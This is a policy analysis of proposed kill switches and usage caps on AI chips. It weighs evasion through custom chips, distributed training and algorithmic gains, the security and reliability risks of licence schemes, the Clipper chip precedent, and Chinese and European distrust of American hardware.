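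The evidence also comes from export bans, which leave a Chinese buyer with no legal Nvidia chip, whereas a chip-level limit would still let the buyer use one under certain conditions. At the prices in the table, Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much peak 4-bit computation per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A limit would have to remove about 70 per cent of the B300's value before the Huawei chip became the better purchase on that measure.

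Huawei's chip compares better on other measures. The two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. For that work, even a small inconvenience might persuade a buyer to choose Huawei's chip instead. A Chinese buyer who suspected that the kill switch was a means of sabotage might refuse the American chip at any price.

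The Council on Foreign Relations warns of the opposite risk, that selling China 3 million H200s, a faster relative of the H100, in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A reliable limit might allow some of those sales without giving China unrestricted use of the chips. But if the limit failed, China would have the computing power despite Huawei's slow progress.

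### Chips for a single buyer and open designs

Large technology companies increasingly design their own AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the most important, followed by Amazon's Trainium chips, while Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

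A rule that covered only Nvidia would therefore leave a large gap, because Nvidia's chips make up only a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the limit doesn't cover some new chips, the unrestricted share of all computing power falls towards those chips' share of new computing power, rather than towards zero. The table assumes that the base of computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and that Huawei makes up 4 per cent of new capacity, which is slightly too high.

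| New chips with the limit | Unrestricted after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 per cent | 15 per cent | 6 per cent |
| All except Huawei's | 41 per cent | 18 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Only Nvidia's | 63 per cent | 49 per cent | 43 per cent |

Custom chips are a serious objection to a rule that defines AI chips by manufacturer, but legislators can fix this by defining them by performance instead. Google, Amazon and Broadcom are American companies, and they depend on TSMC just as Nvidia does. A regulator could require TSMC to check that every design above a performance threshold included the limit. The label "custom" is also becoming less accurate, because Google has begun to supply TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic.

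If developers used open chip designs, governments could not enforce usage caps by regulating a designer such as Nvidia. RISC-V, the best-known open standard for processors, is a published set of instructions that a processor can carry out. Anyone may design a chip around it without buying a licence, and a developer could delete a usage cap from a public design before sending it to a factory.

Designers who use RISC-V still need a factory, memory, and the fast links and software that make thousands of chips useful together. Using RISC-V also doesn't rule out a usage limit. Nvidia's chips already contain small RISC-V processors, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests using them to collect the security blocks' licence requests. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together account for the large majority of AI computing power, so smaller designers can supply only a modest amount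 today, whether or not they use RISC-V.

Proponents' best reply to both custom and open designs is that very few factories can make leading chips. Ansari warns that this advantage is shrinking, and that chip-level limits could take about as long to develop as the advantage lasts. Epoch forecasts that SMIC will remain on older manufacturing processes until at least 2030, which suggests that the advantage could last a little longer for the fastest chips, though it will not last as long for chips that are good enough.

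### Finding large clusters without the chip's help

A government can notice a very large data centre without a switch in every chip. Leading AI supercomputers use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and the size of its cooling equipment. Epoch's catalogue, *AI data centers*, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

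Power monitoring helps most with old chips and Huawei's chips, which are unlikely to have limits. Inspectors or diplomats could ask about a cluster even if its chips sent no reports. But power use does not reveal what the chips are doing. Ansari points out that AI training can look like climate simulation or financial modelling from outside, and he found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

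Smaller training runs are also much harder to detect. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take about 3,200 H100s for 90 days and use roughly 5 megawatts. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts. A government can use satellites and power records to help find a secret rival to the largest laboratories, but it would probably miss a smaller project running on a few thousand old chips.

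## Splitting the work and needing less computation

An owner can obey a usage cap and still train the model it is meant to prevent, without tampering with the chips or finding unrestricted ones. A cap might limit a quantity such as the speed of the links between chips or the total FLOP in a training run, but researchers keep finding ways to train good models with slower links and fewer FLOP. The United States has already tried a crude version of such a cap in its export rules.

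### The slower chips that Nvidia made for China

The US export rule of October 2022 restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded a set level of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, met both conditions. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia told Reuters that the new chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". In March 2023 the company added the H800, an H100 with its data exchange rate cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

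DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists of many smaller networks, called experts. It uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves computation but creates traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to be sent to the right ones.

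DeepSeek designed its software around the slower links. According to its technical report, the chips computed on one batch of data while the results of another were in transit. Each token could go to experts on no more than four servers. On every chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled only communication.

The slower links seem to have slowed DeepSeek's training only a little. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives V3's training computation as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training phase, so each H800 averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, compared with about 4 × 10^14 for an H100. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the links may have slowed training more than this comparison suggests.

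In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and began judging chips by their total computing performance and their performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 failed the new tests, but the chips Nvidia had already sold stayed in China, and V3 came out 14 months later. Nvidia next designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It has only about 15 per cent of the H100's peak 16-bit performance but keeps the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links, which the new tests did not measure.

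Critics can fairly conclude that a threshold just below one product encourages the manufacturer to build another just below the threshold, and that good engineers can make up most of the difference. But the episode is weak evidence against a strict cap. The H800's links were still two-thirds as fast as the A100's, and the rule didn't limit how many H800s a buyer could join together. The proposed limit for links between Fixed Set groups, less than 1 gigabyte a second, is at least 400 times slower than the H800's links, and DeepSeek's methods would not have closed a gap that large.

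### Training with rare exchanges

Low-communication training might close it, because the need for fast links comes from the way developers usually train.

In conventional training, many copies of the model work through different parts of the data. After every step they average their corrections so that they all start the next step identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of V3's size this way would take about 5,000 years over 60-megabit-per-second links.

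Low-communication training lets the copies of the model diverge for a while. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each site starts with the same model and trains it on its own data for perhaps 500 steps. It then sends the other sites the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. All sites then start again from the updated model.

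A hypothetical model has 10 billion parameters and completes one training step a second. At 2 bytes each, its parameters occupy 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits.

- Exchange after every step: 160 gigabits a second
- Exchange after every 500 steps: 160 ÷ 500 = 0.32 gigabits a second

A good fibre connection can carry 0.32 gigabits (0.04 gigabytes) a second, a twenty-fifth of the limit proposed for Fixed Set. That limit would leave conventional training of this model with a twentieth of the bandwidth it needs, but would not slow the low-communication version.

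A trillion-parameter model on the same schedule would need 32 gigabits a second, four times the proposed limit. Compression can bring that under the limit. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) cut the volume of each exchange more than 146-fold by sending only the largest changes, in rounded form.

Some rules that aren't built into the chip have the same weakness. The October 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on large computing clusters, but Ansari notes that a cluster counted only if it exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. Several smaller clusters joined by slow links would not have counted.

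Copies that train separately learn less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend is naively extended to 10,000 sites, training would take six times as much computation to get the same result.

Google is developing these methods for reasons unrelated to caps. In conventional training, one failed chip can hold up the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. A conventional system that could continue without the failed chips did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when the chips were split into eight groups that trained independently. The method also needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth and could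 combine different generations of chips in one run. The largest laboratories therefore have good reason to keep improving it, whether or not any government limits the links between chips.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training: Technical Governance Challenges in a Shifting AI Landscape* (2025) describes two developments that affect caps differently. Large companies are spreading training runs over several of their own data centres, and volunteers or small firms are pooling chips over the internet.

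The companies are further ahead. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at more than 96 per cent of the speed it got from a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, although Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. A rule that counted each building's computation separately would miss much of such a run, but only a few companies, all known to regulators, could attempt one.

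Internet-based runs are harder to supervise and much smaller. The table lists the main completed examples, along with Google's experiment. The FLOP figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter per training token.

| Run | Parameters | Training data | Approximate FLOP | Sites | Quality against central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | Similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took about as much computation |
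| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 at a time | Broadly level with Llama 2 70B, from 2023 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | 141 billion tokens | 8 × 10^21 | 8 groups of chips | Level with conventional training |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors | Training error close to a central reference run |

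Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training, and a blockchain system checked contributions and rewarded contributors. At least 70 people or groups took part over the whole run. They spent about 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models learned from different data. Llama 2 was also nearly three years old, and a newer centrally trained model would have been a harder test.

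Each of these participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so they were not ordinary households either. Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of volunteers with home computers. *Agora* (2026) reports that most contributors to Pluralis-8B used consumer graphics cards during the 40 days of training. The project divided the model among the machines, so no machine had to hold all of it. A limit on data-centre chips would have done little to stop that run, which used about a twentieth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

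A rival, 0G Labs (2026), claims a larger run. It announced that in July 2025 it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second links, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The announcement was a press release, and 0G Labs was only then starting to retrain the model publicly, promising to publish the weights and benchmark results. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of a run's size unless the amount of training data is known.

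### How far scattered training could grow

Epoch AI judged at the end of 2025 that internet-based training at frontier scale was technically feasible, but it doubted that the people involved could collect enough chips. Their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Covenant-72B, completed since then, has not changed that ratio.

The computation in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up with the frontier after about five and a half years. More recent growth may be slower. Covenant-72B, which came roughly 16 months after INTELLECT-1, used eight times as much computation. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

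Epoch AI also looked at earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' machines, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much funding as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, might reach 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI concluded that today's networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold but would probably not catch up with the frontier this decade.

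Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, considers a rich developer instead of volunteers. The developer deliberately spreads its chips over sites too small to need registering under the strictest proposed treaty. In his newer estimate, from May 2026, such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training computation. With ordinary broadband between the sites, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $31 million in hardware, about three times as much as in one place.

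The cost rises steeply after that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, about 120 times as much for ten times the computation. The resulting model would also be worse than one trained centrally with the same computation, because small sites have too little memory for a model of the best size. Rahman estimates that it would only match a model from a central run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Rahman acknowledges the uncertainty. He fitted his model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to far larger runs. He also assumes up to two years of training and an ample supply of fresh data, both of which favour the evader. But Covenant-72B did better than several of his original assumptions, and the methods are still improving.

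His calculations also suggest how strict a cap on links would have to be. Cutting each site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 raises the cost of the 10^25 run about 90-fold, to $2.8 billion. But 10 megabits a second is 1/800 of the limit proposed for Fixed Set. At that speed, moving a 100-billion-parameter model in or out of a group would take nearly two days, which few legitimate users would tolerate. Larger groups would probably need an even tighter cap, because a training run would need fewer of them.

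### Algorithms that need less computation

A cap on FLOP does not depend on the links, but it limits developers less as algorithmic efficiency rises. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation, and it keeps rising because of better training data, model designs and ways of adjusting the parameters.

The open-source project Marin is a recent example. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's first large mixture-of-experts model was 6.7 times as efficient as its older design in theory, and 3.6 times as fast in practice on an older Google chip. In August 2026 Marin began training a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens. Only 23 billion parameters are active at a time, so the run should take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European Union's threshold.

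Mixture-of-experts models achieve some of this saving by exchanging more data between chips. Nvidia argues that their training speed depends on communication as much as on computation, because the chips exchange data at every expert layer. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the fast links, but DeepSeek's effort to manage traffic supports it. A cap on FLOP would encourage developers to use these models, but a cap on links would make them harder to train, so the two caps together would be more difficult to get round than either alone.

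Estimates of the overall rate of progress vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Rahman rounds this to a threefold gain a year. An older OpenAI study of image recognition, by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

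The table shows how each rate would weaken a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives the computation a developer would need with today's methods to match what the cap would permit in three years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Equivalent of the cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 5-fold | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Language models, low end of the range | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
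| Language models, rounded central estimate | 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 64-fold | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Language models, high end of the range | 5.3-fold | About 150-fold | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP |

After a 27-fold gain, matching a run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days would take about 5,900 H100s instead of 160,000. The same stock of unrestricted chips could then support 27 times as many such runs.

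These projections may overstate what somebody with few chips could gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past improvement to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run, and they concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. A developer confined to small runs might therefore improve by much less than 27-fold in three years, though one new idea could change the rate.

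A fixed threshold also goes out of date in the opposite way, covering more models each year as the largest training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest developers. But if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed. The European law allows updates but contains no formula for making them, so officials will have to decide which aim matters more.

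### Computation spent on using a model

A cap on training also does not cover the computation a developer uses after training. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can often match a larger model that answers immediately. Rahman notes that developers can trade training computation for computation during use, or the reverse, and that the computation used to run a model over its life is generally within a factor of ten of the computation used to train it.

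The line between training and use has also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts is the same kind of work as answering customers, and it needs little communication between machines. INTELLECT-2, a project to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, collected attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet. According to Epoch AI, those machines used four times as much computation as the ones that did the training.

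An offline licence would count all of this, but its meter cannot show whether the chips are training a model or running one. An allowance large enough for a company to serve millions of customers could also cover a big training run.

### How a cap could keep up

Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, they would have to cut a cap of 10^26 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^24 within three years to hold it at the same level of capability. Offline licences make this easy in practice, since each new licence can carry a smaller allowance, whereas a limit wired into the chip cannot change. It would be much harder politically, because the lower cap would affect start-ups and large university projects as well as the frontier laboratories. About 1,200 H100s can complete a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

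A treaty might also slow improvements in algorithms. Rahman assumes that under strict international limits on AI development, software would improve by 50 per cent a year, a 3.4-fold gain over three years instead of 27-fold. But nobody has signed such an agreement, and research ideas are much harder to monitor than chips.

The best response to scattered training is to count chips wherever they are. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips in total and has more to hide. Rahman thinks internet bandwidth limits and traffic monitoring are too easy to evade. He recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections, and rules that require clusters to be registered based on their memory as well as their computing speed. He also thinks location checks and offline licences would help if enough chips had them. A licensed chip uses up its allowance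 just as fast wherever it is, so scattering the work defeats Fixed Set much more easily than it defeats an offline licence.

Proponents also rely on the extra cost of scattered training. At 10^25 FLOP the penalty is about threefold, which one year of algorithmic progress would offset. The 120-fold increase in cost between 10^25 and 10^26 is a more serious barrier and supports the view that caps would delay the largest runs for longer than medium-sized ones.

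The remaining defence is that a cap only has to buy time. Let D be the computation that a dangerous model would take with today's methods, C the cap, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. The number of years before the model fits under the cap is:

ln(D ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

If a dangerous model needs ten times the computation the cap permits, and efficiency triples each year, the cap lasts 2.1 years. It lasts 3.9 years at the low end of the range of efficiency gains for language models and 1.4 years at the high end.

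Two years could be valuable if a government used them to prepare defences or negotiate an agreement, but they begin when somebody chooses the cap, which may be long before restricted chips are in wide use. Petrie and Aarne's shortest estimate for getting flexHEG into most frontier computing is 3.7 years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 58 times as efficient by the end of that period, so a cap chosen at the start of the work could be obsolete before most of the chips enforcing it arrived.

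## The switch as a security weakness and a cause of distrust

A kill switch or usage cap might do harm by stopping the wrong chips, even if no owner could remove it and nobody could replace the chips. An attacker might take control of it, a fault might trigger it, or the government that controls it might use it against a customer who has broken no rule. Buyers who fear any of this have a reason to avoid American hardware.

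### Nvidia's argument

The best-known statement of the case is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which David Reber, the company's chief security officer, published in August 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia the week before about hidden controls in its chips. Reber was therefore probably trying to reassure Chinese customers as well as to dissuade American legislators. His argument has four premises:

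1. A built-in switch is a single point of failure.
2. Hackers and hostile governments will find it and exploit it.
3. Users cannot remove it, so the weakness is permanent.
4. Customers will stop trusting American technology.

The worry about a single point of failure comes from the engineering principle of defence in depth, which means layering protections so that no single fault can bring down a system. AI chips already fall short of this. Nvidia signs the H100's firmware, so a thief with its signing key could sign a version that disabled the chip. But someone would still have to install that version on each machine, whereas under a licence scheme, chips would stop working if the issuing office failed to renew their licences. A kill switch therefore adds another way for many chips to fail at once.

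The main proposals for the switch are public, so attackers would not need to discover that it exists, though Reber writes as though it would be secret. What attackers would gain by capturing the switch depends on its design.

| Design | If an attacker steals the signing key | If an attacker cuts off the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Command that stops a chip | The attacker can stop chips | Chips keep running |
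| Offline licence | The attacker can let chips run without permission | Chips stop when their licences run out |
| Rules that the authority can change | The attacker can loosen the rules or make them impossible to meet | The old rules stay in force |

Reber's phrase "a gift to hackers" describes a stop command well. It is less accurate for an offline licence, because a stolen key would help smugglers rather than saboteurs. To stop chips, a saboteur would have to disable the issuing office until owners ran out of spare licences, which would take about a month if owners kept four weekly licences in reserve. An intruder in a data centre's own network could also delete its spare licences, but they could already shut down machines or erase models.

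A bug in the program that reads licences could also let an attacker into the chip. Petrie's design makes the licence a small file that needs only four checks, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Nvidia also compares kill switches with Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in processors that governments and industry hurried to eliminate. Reber argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. But Reber assumes that a licence check is a vulnerability, which is what the two sides disagree about.

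He likens a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts it with the optional software that lets people find or wipe a lost phone. His claim about user control is correct, because an owner who could remove the limit would not be bound by it. Proponents therefore cannot give owners that control without defeating the purpose of the switch, and can only argue that the benefit is worth it. His use of "permanent" is more doubtful, since a chipmaker could withdraw a firmware licence with an update, though it could not remove a limit built into the circuits.

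The statement lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the devices that contain Nvidia's processors. A rule that covered only data-centre AI chips would exempt most of these devices. It would still affect a hospital that sent its scans to a cloud service for analysis, and the harm from a mistaken shutdown will grow as more services depend on data centres.

### The Clipper chip

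Nvidia cites as historical evidence the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US government announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied its cipher and kept the details secret. With each call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of the call's key, which the government could decrypt. Police who had intercepted a call would learn the chip's serial number and ask two agencies for their shares of that chip's master key, both of which were needed. This arrangement is called key escrow.

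Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had planned a telephone encryption device with no government access. Officials worried that criminals would use it and persuaded the company to adopt Clipper instead, promising to buy a significant number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. No other company made a full product with Clipper.

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, samples of a related device and agreed to let him publish his results. In April 1994 he wrote a paper describing a flaw in the part that was supposed to guarantee government access. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the locked copy of the key arrived with it and passed a check, but the check was too weak to rule out false copies. A user could therefore use the strong encryption and keep the government from listening. The New York Times put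 the story on its front page.

The government replied on 2 June with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which pointed out that the method did not let anyone read another person's messages and that, by Blaze's own account, it took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call. Government researchers had known that users could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble. The agency added that anyone who wanted to avoid the feature would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the call a second time.

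The flaw helped users escape the government but did not help hackers attack users. Nvidia cites it as proof that a built-in control invites attack, but it is better evidence that owners will remove a limit. The government's reply in effect admitted that owners could also find a substitute.

Blaze's other criticisms support Nvidia more directly. He thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, partly because the growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target. He also thinks it would have failed because software was beginning to encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required special hardware for the same job. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules on encryption and given up on escrow.

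The economic reason does not apply to AI chips, because no free program can replace 100,000 processors. The problem of the database applies only in part, because a licensing authority would need to guard its signing keys but not a secret for every customer.

Blaze also reports that in 2010, after the government had given up, American investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from recovering evidence. They got what they needed in other ways, often from the computers at either end. Those figures predate the encryption that is now standard on phones, but they are still a reason not to assume that a government has no alternative to a built-in control. It has alternatives for chips in domestic data centres, but far fewer for smuggled ones.

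### Disabling a chip and reading a message

A thief with Clipper's keys could have listened to calls without anyone noticing, including calls recorded years earlier, and nothing could have made those calls private again. By contrast, a disabled chip is obvious within minutes, and a new licence can restart it unless the switch is designed to destroy the chip. The licence also contains no information about the data on the chip.

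In other respects the switch is more dangerous than Clipper's escrowed keys. A thief with an escrowed key still has to intercept each conversation, but a stop command could reach every connected chip at once. Losing a service for six hours may also harm a hospital or power company more than having its messages read. Clipper is therefore a poor guide to the technical risk of a kill switch. It is more useful as evidence of how customers react to a control that a government holds and will not let them inspect.

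### Shutting down by accident

No attacker is needed for a licence to fail. Suppose each chip renews its licence once a week and each renewal has a probability p of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that a job on n chips loses at least one of them in a given week is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 100,000, a job on 10,000 chips has about a 9.5 per cent chance of losing at least one chip each week, and a job on 100,000 chips has about a 63 per cent chance. The smaller job would lose about five chips a year on average and the larger one about 52, and each loss could hold up a conventional training run. The larger job's risk would fall to 1 per cent a week only if renewals failed no more than about once in 10 million attempts.

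Those figures are small compared with ordinary breakdowns. Google's simulation of low-communication training assumed that each chip fails about once a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 1,900 chips a week, or one every five minutes. Its operator would already need spare chips and frequent saved copies of the model, so one more failure a week would hardly matter.

Failures with a common cause are a much more serious problem. A faulty firmware release, a lost signing key or a closed office could stop every chip at once. A single authority that failed in only one week out of 100,000 would go about 1,900 years between failures, which is not realistic for any office. At an illustrative $2 an hour for an H100, a one-day stoppage would cost the operator of 100,000 chips $4.8 million. A one-day stoppage of all 20 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by the end of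 2025 would cost $960 million.

The obvious remedy is a grace period, during which a chip keeps running after its licence expires so that the owner can try again to renew it. If the second attempt also fails once in 100,000 times, independently of the first, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10 billion, and a job on 100,000 chips would lose a chip this way about once in 100,000 weeks. A grace period of several days would also cover a short closure of the office that issues licences.

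But the chip gives the same extra time to an owner whom the regulator has deliberately refused. The table shows how much computation H100s could do in a grace period if each ran at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

| Grace period | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 days | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The larger cluster can reach the threshold in the European Union's AI Act in three days and the old American reporting threshold in 30 days. Spare licences have the same drawback, because the regulator is concerned with how much computation an owner can do after the last approval.

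A regulator could make the grace period shorter for large clusters, or let chips run slowly during it. At a tenth of normal speed, 30 days on 100,000 chips would yield 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. The slower speed would help an enforcer, but a hospital might not get its results on time. In the embedded off-switch design, allowances return to zero when the power goes off, so a grace period would help after a power cut only if it began when the chip restarted. The chip would then need to keep a record that it had already used one, or the owner could get another by restarting it.

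Petrie and Aarne's design goals for flexHEG include rare false alarms and little effect on reliability. They suggest either allowing regular maintenance or configuring the hardware to tolerate partial failures. Those measures would help with isolated faults, but not when the authority that every chip depends on is unavailable.

### Chinese suspicion

Distrust arose before any AI chip carried a kill switch. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers (Fortune, 2025). Earlier that month, Nvidia had said it would resume sales of the chip, which the US government had halted.

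According to TRT World, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a way to access or control them remotely.

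This episode at least partly supports Nvidia's premise about trust. A proposal in Washington was enough to give a foreign regulator grounds for suspicion, and Nvidia could not easily prove that its chips lacked a feature.

Chinese officials then restricted purchases, though it is unclear how much security concerns influenced them. From about August 2025, Beijing in effect blocked sales of the H20. In January 2026 the authorities told customs agents not to admit the H200 and told technology companies to buy it only when necessary, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. The authorities gave no reasons. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) listed security, support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington as possible motives.

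Chinese companies do not seem to have shared the regulator's doubts, or they placed orders despite them. They had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) described the request as a sign that the ministry might relax its curbs. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* then reported that those three companies had ordered more than 3 million of the cards.

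Demand on that scale is good evidence that the accusations of 2025 did not turn Chinese buyers against Nvidia. It is weak evidence that they would accept a real kill switch, because nobody has offered them a chip with one. Beijing can also forbid purchases that the companies want to make.

Removing kill switches from the debate would not end the dispute either, because Beijing has reasons to distrust American suppliers that are unrelated to what is inside the chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's anger in July 2026 at the addition of three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the American defence bill. *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (CNA, 2026) reports that Washington announced in November that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to supply large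 volumes of advanced computing to companies based in China.

### Fears among allies

European governments worry instead that Washington could cut off services they already rely on. They most often cite the case of the International Criminal Court. ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him. In August 2025 the United States also sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, one of the court's judges. Within days he lost his hotel bookings and the use of American credit cards, according to The Straits Times' *Life without US tech?*.

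The fear is widespread in Europe. InfoCom's *Οι Ευρωπαίοι ανησυχούν για πιθανή διακοπή αμερικανικών ψηφιακών υπηρεσιών* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 5,079 people in all 27 European Union countries, in which 86 per cent thought a sudden American restriction on digital services was possible and 59 per cent considered it already a real and specific risk. In June the European Commission proposed measures to build up European chips, cloud services and AI.

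That month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos AI models after an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls European fears overblown. He sees the order as a hasty use of the only tool available, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without damaging its most profitable companies. But he reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models that summer and came home without it.

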